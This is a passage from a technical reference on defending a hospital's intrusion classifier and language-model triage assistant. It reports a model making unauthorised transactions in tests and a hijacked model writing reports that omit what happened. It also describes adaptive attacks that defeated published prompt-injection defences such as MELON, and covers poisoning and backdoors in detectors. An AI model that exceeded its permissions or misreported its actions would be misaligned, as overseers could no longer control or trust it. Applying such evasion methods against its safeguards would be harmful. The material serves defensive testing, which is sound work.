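Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a written rule. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. Instructions on when to ask the user for approval cut this to 7.4%, which is still far too high for a hospital to rely on such instructions. The tests used ambiguous tasks rather than injections, but an attacker would have reason to look for cases where the instructions fail.

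Human approval can also fail, because a hijacked model can write a convincing report that leaves out what happened, as the competition showed. Analysts should therefore see the original log entries beside the model's explanation before they approve an action. This matters most when the action is isolating a machine, because an attacker could want the hospital to disconnect a healthy server as much as to ignore an infected one.

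| Action | Permission | Limit that software enforces | Worst result of a successful injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Allowed for alerts and the related logs and email | Read-only copies; no patient records, passwords or internet access | The model believes a false statement |
| Query | Allowed for searches fixed by alert type | Checked values only; results stay inside the triage system | A misleading search, or one that finds nothing |
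| Recommend | Allowed to summarise, rank and raise priority | Cannot close an alert or send messages outside the team; staff review a random sample of low-ranked alerts | A real attack waits longer for attention |
| Isolate a machine | May only propose it | An analyst approves after seeing the original log; the tool refuses machines on a list of critical medical systems | An analyst wrongly approves, and a non-critical machine goes offline until someone reconnects it |

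## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works

Most of the defences for the hospital's classifier and assistant come with a published attack success rate. Before relying on a rate, the team needs to know what the attackers in the test could do.

The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of known attacks. Suppose the team downloads 200 prompt injections and its filter blocks them all. That result covers only those 200 texts, some of which the filter's developers may have used to train it. A criminal who finds out which filter the hospital uses can reword an instruction until it gets through. An adaptive test allows for this by letting the attacker study the defence, see what fails and try again.

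### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The study, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is in the USENIX Security 2026 programme.

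Its attacks all use a loop that proposes text, scores how close it came to working, and builds new attempts from the best ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. A gradient search uses the defended model's internal calculations to choose tokens, but it is unreliable on text, and they used it on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and training rewards it for the better ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth method, more than 500 people devised attacks in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

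| Family | Defences | Claimed, or measured with fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for the first two; 96–98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 0–28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% or more for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
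| Checks the attacker shouldn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near-zero misses for Data Sentinel; 0% for MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success in every case for Data Sentinel; 95% for MELON |

The rows are not a ranking, because the researchers mostly tested each defence on its own benchmark. The results for MELON show how much more often an attack can succeed when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama model when it was given no information about this check. When given full details of the defence, it soon found instructions that applied only in the real run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

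With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that prompting defences add no robustness. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show this. They also gave the search attack each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may not see. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and several newer ones resist injection much better, as the previous section showed.

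### The same mistake with image classifiers

The same problem had arisen earlier with defences for images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked largely by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Some, for example, cleaned the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as usual but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which was accurate enough to guide the attack. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not rely on hiding gradients, and the claims made for it held up.

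By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 defences they selected. Developers had often tested their defences with an adaptive attack designed for an older one. The problem has persisted. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers had considered attacks designed specifically against it outside their paper's scope.

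### What an attacker learns from failed attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, introduces a benchmark that measures how much a language-model attacker gains by learning from failure. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does an office task, such as drafting support replies or rating a supplier, and an attacker controls part of its input. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defending model starts afresh each round. Three models played both roles in 945 contests.

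| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. Success was still rising at round 15, a limit that the researchers chose to save computing time. (The conference abstract gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

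Jain and colleagues checked whether the gain came from learning rather than from extra attempts by running some scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the replies. This attacker won none of 36 contests, while the attacker that could see them won 13 of 36. Both had a limit of 15 attempts.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In repeat tests, Opus revealed another user's password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores for a conference paper, Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. The hospital therefore has to test a model on alerts before choosing it for alert triage, rather than rely on its average score.

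### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The chance reaches 95% after 299 attempts. Cutting the single-attempt rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance.

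Real attempts are often not independent, and the error can go either way.

The weakness may be confined to a few alerts. Suppose 1% of alerts always fool the assistant and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen alert have only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can choose among alerts will eventually find a weak one.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts are more likely to succeed in later ones. In the benchmark, attackers succeeded in 3 of the 945 first rounds (0.32%). If the later rounds had been independent repeats of the first, attackers would have succeeded in about 4.7% of contests by round 15. They actually succeeded in 11.4%.

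The defender can also learn. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, letting the defending model remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A hospital analyst who notices strange text in failed logins can block the sender, which ends the attacker's series of attempts early.

Saved attacks are only partly reusable. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, and 67.2% of trials succeeded against the same model, compared with 11.8% against a different one. Criminals who practise on a copy of the hospital's open-weight model are closer to the same-model case.

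### Running the test

1. **State the threat model.** Write down what the attacker wants, can change and knows. Assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence, because designs leak and many are public.
2. **Set the budget.** Fix the number of attempts, the computing power and the staff time, and report success at several points along the way. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours.
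3. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with a simple attack and aiming it at the one or two parts on which the defence really depends. The score that guides the attack has to track actual success, or even a perfect search will optimise the wrong thing. It also helps to use several attackers. In the benchmark, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests.
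4. **Add people.** In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted in the twelve-defence study, at least one person succeeded in every scenario and the program in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Testers should know which defence they face and see what the system did in response.
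5. **Measure the harm to normal use.** Run ordinary work through the same version with the same settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard, the filter that had resisted best. A filter that blocks everything would have a perfect security score.
6. **Report the uncertainty, and check the scoring.** No successes in 15 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. The definition of success matters too. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for forbidden content instead of mainly the relevant fields, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152. Automated scoring can also reward the wrong thing: one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers raised its score simply by repeating the target phrase many times. Someone should read a sample of the successes and failures.

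### Signs of false robustness

A low attack success rate may mean that the defence is strong or the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a broken attack. Each comes from comparing a stronger attack with a weaker one, or a search with its theoretical limit.

| Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a multi-step one | The multi-step search is getting stuck or contains an error, since it should do at least as well |
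| An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with full access | The gradients are misleading, so the fully informed attacker should stop relying on them |
| Random guessing finds harmful changes that a gradient search misses | Harmful changes exist within the limit, and the search is failing to find them |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise success | The attack is flawed, because every smaller change is still available |
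| Allowing unlimited changes does not bring success to 100% | The attack is flawed, because it could replace the input altogether |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates the last sign with pictures. If an attacker can change every colour value by half of its full range, they can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For the hospital, a warning sign would be an attack that succeeds less often when it can add 100 packets to a connection than when it can add only 10.

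Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs. A team will also overestimate its defence if it tests with a weak attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that papers promoting new attacks use different settings and numbers of calls to the model, so published results may make an attack look stronger than it is.

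### Would a real intruder go to this trouble?

Many practitioners doubt it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any real incident involved adversarial examples. The crudely altered phishing pages described at the start of this reference come from the same paper. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field and needed 320 and 608 queries.

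Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers are wrong to test models alone, since a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and a spammer has to get past them all. The first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated probing. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so defenders should spend first on the most likely threats. On this view, a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is still worth having, because such attackers are more common.

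The argument applies well to network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that an intruder can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that the detector isn't built to answer outsiders' queries. Simple changes made without seeing how the detector responds are more practical and take almost no effort. If the hospital spent its whole budget on resisting a mathematically optimal attack, an intruder might still get through by sending data more slowly.

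However, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers, and successful evasions may never be recorded in an incident database. An attacker can also adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that makes random changes and keeps the best ones.

Adapting an attack to a defence has also become easier since 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In the twelve-defence study, only the attack on RPO used the defended model's gradients. The search program needed little human guidance, and its successful runs took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. It tried known tricks until one worked and didn't appear to invent any new kind. The attackers in Jain and colleagues' benchmark were ordinary commercial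 models.

Neither study measures how much money such an attack costs or how often criminals attempt one, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power. But for language models, adaptation no longer requires a specialist. The hospital should therefore test its classifier with simple, blind changes first, because the classifier is private and hard to query. Its assistant needs the full adaptive test from the start, because it runs on public weights and reads text that anyone can write.

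### A test plan for the hospital

The plan below uses 300 recorded attacks to test the classifier and 60 alerts about real attacks to test the assistant. Both sets should cover many separate intrusions, because the team learns little more from ten nearly identical connections in one intrusion than from one of them. If two attacking models each make 100 attempts on every alert, the assistant has to run 12,000 times, which takes about 33 hours at 10 seconds a run. Even if every attempt fails, the result is consistent with these attackers succeeding on up to about 5% of similar alerts with the same number of attempts.

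| | Traffic classifier | Alert assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A malicious connection scores as harmless and still does its job | The assistant ranks a real attack as low priority, or proposes isolating a healthy machine |
| What the attacker controls | One infected computer: the timing, size and amount of its traffic | The text in one log field or email |
| What the attacker knows | Round 1: nothing. Round 2: a copy of the classifier and its scores | The weights, standing instructions, filters and permissions |
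| Budget | Round 1: 20 simple changes chosen in advance. Round 2: 1,000 attempts per connection | 100 attempts per alert, with results after 1, 10 and 100 |
| Who attacks | A search program and a network specialist | Two different language models, then two people for a week |
| Confirming success | Replay successful changes on an isolated network to check that the attack still works | A person reads every apparent success and a sample of failures |
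| Checking the attack | Larger permitted changes must not lower success; random guessing must not beat the search | More attempts and more knowledge should raise success; include an unprotected version for comparison |
| Normal use | Extra false alarms per day on recent harmless traffic | Share of ordinary alerts ranked correctly, and time per alert |
| Result to report | Success rate by round and type of attack, with a 95% interval | Share of alerts with at least one success, with a 95% interval |
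| Decision | Fix whatever the simple changes defeat before paying for round 2 | If a success could do more than delay an alert, reduce the assistant's permissions before adding filters |
| When to repeat | After each retraining or change of measurements | After any change to the model, quantization, instructions, filters or tools |

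## Building and judging a machine-learning intrusion detector

The hospital's classifier is an intrusion detection system, software that watches networks or computers for signs of attack. It could withstand every attack in that test plan and still be useless in daily use, because analysts may stop reading its alerts if nearly all are false. The number of false alarms depends on choices the team makes while building the classifier, and published scores for similar detectors are a poor guide to that number.

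### What the detector measures

The team first decides what data to collect. A network sensor copies the packets that pass one point in the network. It covers devices on which the hospital can't install software, such as many scanners and infusion pumps, but encryption hides most of what the packets contain. Host records come from the computers themselves and list events such as a program starting, opening a file or contacting an address. They show which program made a connection, but they cover only computers that run the recording software, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off.

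Most network detectors group packets into flows. A flow contains all the packets, in both directions, that share the same two addresses, two port numbers (which identify the services at either end) and protocol within a set time. Software then computes features for each flow, such as its duration, the number of bytes sent each way and the average time between packets. The detector learns from these features, and encryption leaves most of them intact. But a detector that judges each flow separately can't tell whether a failed connection is an accident or one of 10,000 in a row. The detector may therefore also need features that describe a device's recent activity.

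### Known attacks or normal behaviour

Signature rules look for known attacks without machine learning. A specialist describes an attack, for instance by a byte sequence or the address of a criminal's server, and a program such as Suricata raises an alert when traffic matches. A supervised classifier, such as the hospital's, learns from flows labelled malicious or harmless. An anomaly detector learns only from harmless traffic, scores how unusual each new flow is, and flags any that score above a threshold. An allowlist is a much simpler way to look for unusual behaviour, since it just flags any program or destination that isn't on a list of familiar ones.

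| Type | Catches | Misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rules | Attacks that someone has already described | New attacks, and old ones altered enough to avoid a match | Ordinary traffic that matches a broad rule |
| Supervised classifier | Attacks that resemble its labelled examples | Attacks unlike anything in its training data | A large backup that looks like data theft |
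| Anomaly detector | Unfamiliar attacks that change the measured behaviour | An intruder who uses a stolen password and behaves like staff | A new scanner or a software update |
| Allowlist | Unfamiliar programs or destinations | Attacks that use familiar ones | Newly installed software |

According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), signature systems have high precision on known attacks but fail entirely on new variants. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. Signature rules can also produce too many alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined Suricata rules in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, and cites earlier research in which rules that were too general caused analysts a lot of unnecessary work. A minority of rules produced most of the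 alerts, and the vast majority never triggered. Rewriting a handful of rules may therefore reduce the hospital's false alarms more cheaply than buying a new detector.

Allowlists can also do surprisingly well. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that analyse host records. They built an allowlist from the names and file paths of the programs that ran during the training period. On key measures of alert quality, it matched or beat the learned detectors they selected on their four main datasets. Their own learned system clearly outperformed the other learned systems only on the dataset with the most informative records. Learned detectors may still be useful because an intruder who knows about the allowlist can give a malicious program a familiar name, but a learned detector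 that can't beat such a list isn't worth the expense.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the hospital's network produces 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is just under 1%. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 840 hours of work a day.

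If π is the share of events that are malicious, d the share of malicious events that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Half the alerts are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives

f = πd / (1 − π) ≈ 0.00001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.001%.

The detector must therefore flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundredth of its present rate. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because catching all 100 would raise its precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%.

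*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument with a smaller example. Axelsson assumed a site with a million audit records a day and two attacks, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught all the attack records, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected the person on duty to learn to ignore every alarm. Axelsson's attack rate was an assumption, and the hospital's true rate is also unknown.

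Counting intrusions instead of events lets the team set a stricter threshold, which produces fewer false alarms. If an intrusion produces ten events and the detector has a 30% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided the results are independent. In practice, events from the same intrusion often resemble each other, so the real chance is lower. Grouping alerts by device also helps, because one misconfigured printer may cause hundreds of them.

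The team should set the threshold according to how many alerts staff can check. If they can check 100 a day, the threshold should be the score that about 100 of the 10 million daily events exceed. The team has to estimate this score from several days of traffic, because a sample of 100,000 events would contain only about one event that scores above it.

### Why near-perfect scores mislead

Test datasets often contain far more attacks than a real network does. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) audited a dataset in which 20.5% of 3.6 million flows were attacks. The detector in the hospital example would have 99.6% precision on that mix and 1% on the hospital's network.

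A false-positive rate that is good by research standards can still be far too high. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports an accuracy of 99.84% on a popular dataset and presents a false-positive rate below 5% as low enough to prevent alert fatigue. At 5%, the hospital would get 500,000 false alarms a day. The system's actual rate may be much lower, but a buyer can't tell whether it is from "below 5%".

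The data may also contain errors. CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets, contains simulated attacks and automated imitations of ordinary users on a test network. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found several faults in how the dataset's creators had turned the recorded packets into labelled flows.

- **Split connections.** A normal connection ends after both sides have announced that they have finished sending. The dataset's software closed the flow after the first announcement and put the leftover packets into a new flow with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.
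- **Labels by time and address.** The creators labelled everything between an attacker and a victim during a set period as an attack, even when the connection failed. About two thirds of the infected computers' attempts to contact the botnet's control server were rejected, so no harmful traffic followed.
- **A broken attack.** One tool, meant to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, instead asked the server to close them.

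The faults affected what the detector learned. One classifier recognised botnet traffic partly by the packets that signal a refused connection. After Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows and labels, its F1 score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Its overall accuracy stayed at 0.99 because harmless flows and a few large attack classes made up most of the data. The F1 score was zero for one type of attack on web databases, which had only 12 flows left in the corrected data. A second study, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found duplicated and misordered packets, and attacks that were not labelled as attacks.

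Better data raised the scores in this case, but those scores still come from one simulated network, where an attack may differ from ordinary traffic for trivial reasons. In *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024), packet size alone was enough to detect one attack perfectly. Models that used the time of recording also scored well, but they could not detect the same attacks in another dataset.

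### Leakage between training and test data

A test is also too easy if the training data reveals the answers. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined models that classify encrypted traffic. Most of these models had borrowed their design and pre-training from language models. The hardest task was to identify, from a single packet, which of 120 websites someone was visiting. Earlier researchers had split the packets at random, so packets from the same connection could appear in both the training and the test data.

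This meant a model could match a test packet to a connection in its training data and copy that connection's label. TCP, the usual internet protocol, numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point, so packets with similar numbers probably belong to the same connection. When Zhao and colleagues randomised these numbers and the timestamps in the test data, the accuracy of ET-BERT, one of the best-known models, fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. They also tested the models with each connection kept entirely in either the training or the test data.

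| Model | Accuracy, packets divided at random | Accuracy, connections kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder (the researchers' own) | 88.6% | 77.3% |

Part of the fall may have come from the training set, which in the corrected test was also smaller and had equal numbers of packets per website. However, the experiment with randomised numbers shows that ET-BERT relied heavily on the shortcut. Pre-training contributed almost nothing to its original score, since a version that started from random weights reached 97.1%.

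Simple models did better than all of these in the corrected test. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, averaged an F1 score of 82.4% across the websites, compared with 69.2% for Pcap-Encoder. Without network addresses, LightGBM's score fell to 40.6%, so it had mostly learned which addresses belong to which website.

Models still did well on some tasks after the correction. On one dataset, every model still distinguished malware traffic from ordinary traffic with at least 97.6% accuracy. This offers limited reassurance, because the dataset contains only ten malicious and ten ordinary applications, and the same ones appear in training and testing. The models that judge whole flows also did better when they could use several packets, and netFound reached 90.8% on the websites.

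These problems have been common for years. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem in 90% of them, and 73% had trained on information that wouldn't be available in practice. More than half had tested only in a laboratory, used unsuitable performance measures or defined the attacker poorly. In a survey, all 49 authors who replied accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

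Arp and colleagues also showed how such a mistake can affect an Android malware detector. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malware from Chinese stores, one classifier caught 96.4% of the malware. The address of Google's store was among the features it relied on most. When the malware also came from Google's store, the classifier caught 84.6%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

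### Training on one network and testing on another

Testing a detector on a network it wasn't trained on removes many of these shortcuts. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the best model reached 95.08% accuracy on one dataset and 99.79% on another when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other.

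*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) describes similar results from other researchers. In one study, near-perfect detection fell to chance level on other datasets. In another, average F1 scores fell by up to 30 percentage points. Anomaly detectors also did substantially worse on unfamiliar networks, although they need no examples of attacks.

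To investigate why, Hakim and colleagues trained four small models on traffic from one industrial test network and tried them on two others. Because exact port numbers can reveal which dataset a flow comes from, they replaced the numbers with four broad categories. The two best models then used the categories as a shortcut instead. The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one of the new networks, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the other.

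The mix of traffic also affected which of the two new networks seemed harder for the models. One seemed harder with equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples, and the other with the natural mix. Further training on a small labelled sample from a new network helped some models much more than others.

This was a severe test because the three datasets shared few features. The models got only 16 yes-or-no values, none about timing or volume, and one network's data lacked four of them. A detector with more information might transfer better. Still, the hospital has good reason, given these results, not to trust a vendor's results from somebody else's network. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) points out that the same attack can produce different traffic on different networks, and that real recordings are hard to share because they may contain confidential data.

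The term "cross-dataset" also needs checking. *From Detection to Response* uses it for a system that scored 95.30% on a second dataset, but the researchers adjusted the system's training for that dataset. They apparently retrained it on the new data, so the result shows that the design can learn from both networks, but not that a detector trained on one works on the other.

### Drift and retraining

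The hospital's own network also changes as staff install software, replace devices and move services. This change, called drift, can make a threshold outdated even if the detector still ranks attacks above most harmless traffic. *IDSForge* (2026) identifies drift as one cause of high false-positive rates in anomaly detectors.

The simpler remedy is to recalibrate, which means choosing a new threshold from recent harmless traffic. This can restore the intended number of false alarms, but the detector learns nothing new. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector for an industrial test system that learned from 2015 data and did much worse on data from later years. Recalibration can keep such a detector useful for longer, but the test system's operation had changed, and retraining was more reliable. Recalibration is also a security risk, because if the supposedly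 harmless traffic includes an intruder's activity, the new threshold may be high enough to let that activity through.

To decide when to retrain the detector, the team can compare each feature's distribution in recent traffic and in the training data. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) lists several statistical tests that researchers use to trigger retraining. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of events at or below each value in the two datasets and reports the largest difference. With millions of events, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the team should base its decision on the size of the difference.

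Retraining the classifier requires new labels. If analysts label only what the detector flags, the classifier will never learn from the attacks it missed. Labelling a random sample helps little, because 1,000 events would have only about a 1% chance of containing a malicious one. The team should instead label some events that scored just below the threshold, along with everything it can reconstruct from confirmed incidents.

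### Slow poisoning

An intruder can exploit the updates by changing what counts as normal. Suppose an anomaly detector raises an alert when a computer sends out more than 1.5 times as much data in a day as its daily average for the previous week. A computer usually sends 200 megabytes a day. The intruder raises this by 40% each week, which stays below the limit. After seven weeks, the computer is sending about 2.1 gigabytes a day, more than ten times the original amount, and the detector has raised no alerts.

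A second comparison with a fixed, trusted period would raise an alert in the second week, when the computer reaches 1.96 times its original average. The fixed comparison will also flag legitimate growth, so someone has to review the trusted period periodically. The team can also add an absolute limit for each type of device, since there is never a good reason for an infusion pump to send gigabytes to the internet.

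Sudden poisoning may need very little data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data planted backdoors in flow-based detectors, with almost no effect on how they handled clean traffic. In a training set of 10 million flows, that would be 100 flows, which an infected computer could produce in minutes. For this to work on the hospital's classifier, the intruder would normally need those flows to be labelled "harmless", which could easily happen if the team gives that label to everything that raised no alarm. Spelter and colleagues propose looking for the features that a trigger depends on and comparing the suspect detector with a simplified copy. The hospital can also limit each device's influence, as described in the section on poisoned data.

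Some detectors store old examples and reuse them at every update so that they can still detect earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a corrupted example in this store affects all later updates. After an incident, the team therefore has to clean the store as well as replace the detector.

### Evasion with valid traffic

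Published evasion attacks can make detectors seem more vulnerable than they are, because many of them change features in ways that no real connection could produce. For example, an altered flow might have an average packet size larger than its maximum. When *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applied rules that exclude such contradictions, the severity of most attack methods fell by 52% to 99.8%. Some methods stayed effective, and the most realistic one changed only a few features.

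A consistent set of feature values may not correspond to a working attack, so the hospital's test plan replays altered connections on an isolated network. Adversarial training with realistic changes can help against altered attacks that do work. It shouldn't replace tests on unfamiliar traffic, since Hakim and colleagues found no link between a model's resistance to evasion and its ability to work on another network.

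### Evidence from working security teams

*ConCap* (2025) reports that practitioners value machine learning's analytical abilities, but that modern security operations centres are overwhelmed with false alarms and industry experts are sceptical of published results. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* cites an early observation by Sommer and Paxson that anomaly detection based on machine learning was extensively researched but rarely used in operation.

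Much of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. For example, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of analysts' views whose title includes "99% false positives". That figure is close to the hospital calculation, but the study was qualitative, so it shouldn't be taken as a measured rate for security teams in general.

Teams often deal with a noisy rule by adding exceptions, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these accumulate and persist. An old exception can let an intruder go undetected, so each one should have an owner and an expiry date. Tools that sort alerts afterwards, including the language-model agents in the next section, can't fully make up for a bad detector. *Ruling the Unruly* notes that machine-learning tools at this stage often fail because they receive poor-quality alerts.

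### An acceptance test for the hospital

The team should test the classifier on the hospital's own traffic before relying on it. The test below assumes analysts can check 50 of the classifier's alerts a day.

1. **Split the data by time.** Train on January to June, set the threshold on July and test on August and September. Leave a few days out between the periods so that no connection spans two of them, and check that no known intrusion does either. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that results are invalid if the training data is more recent than the test data. Keep the natural mix of traffic, and don't change the detector or its threshold after looking at the August data.
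2. **Measure precision at 50 alerts a day.** Take the 50 highest-scoring alerts from each day and have analysts check a random ten. Over 61 days, that makes 610 alerts and about 50 hours of work. If 10% are real, the 95% interval is roughly 8% to 12%, or wider if many alerts come from the same incident. Also record how many alerts the July threshold would have produced each day, because a live system can't wait until midnight to choose the top 50.
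3. **Stage some intrusions.** Real attacks may be too rare to show what the detector misses, so have testers carry out 20 harmless imitations during August and September. Some should belong to attack families that are completely absent from the training data, as in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). Leave them out of the precision figure. If the detector catches 16 of the 20, the true rate could still be anywhere from 56% to 94%.
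4. **Compare it with simple rules.** Give the existing signature rules and an allowlist of each device's usual destinations the same 50 alerts a day. Rank the rules' alerts by severity and the allowlist's by how few other devices contact the destination. The analysts who check the alerts shouldn't know which method raised them.
5. **Leave out one hospital.** Train again without any traffic from one of the group's hospitals, then test there. A large fall suggests that the detector has learned local details, and that it will need retraining when the group adds a site.
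6. **Look for shortcuts.** List the features that most affect the detector's decisions and ask a network specialist whether each has a plausible connection with an attack. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, in *ShortcutCatcher*, automate part of this check by comparing a model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on a separate dataset. Remove suspicious features and repeat the test on a later month, since August and September are no longer unseen.

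The classifier passes if it catches staged intrusions that the rules and the allowlist miss, at a precision the analysts find acceptable. If its results get worse from August to September, the team should set a retraining schedule before deploying it. If the simple methods catch the same intrusions, the hospital should use them instead, because they are easier to explain and give an attacker less training data to poison.

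## Using language-model agents to investigate alerts

Even with a good intrusion detector, someone has to work out what each alert means. An agent is a language model that does this by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to look at next. So far, the hospital's assistant runs only searches fixed in advance for each type of alert. An agent that picks its own searches can follow up something unexpected, but an instruction hidden in a log can then influence which searches it runs.

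### One alert, step by step

Suppose the classifier flags a connection at 2:14 a.m. in which a hospital computer sent 1.8 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address.

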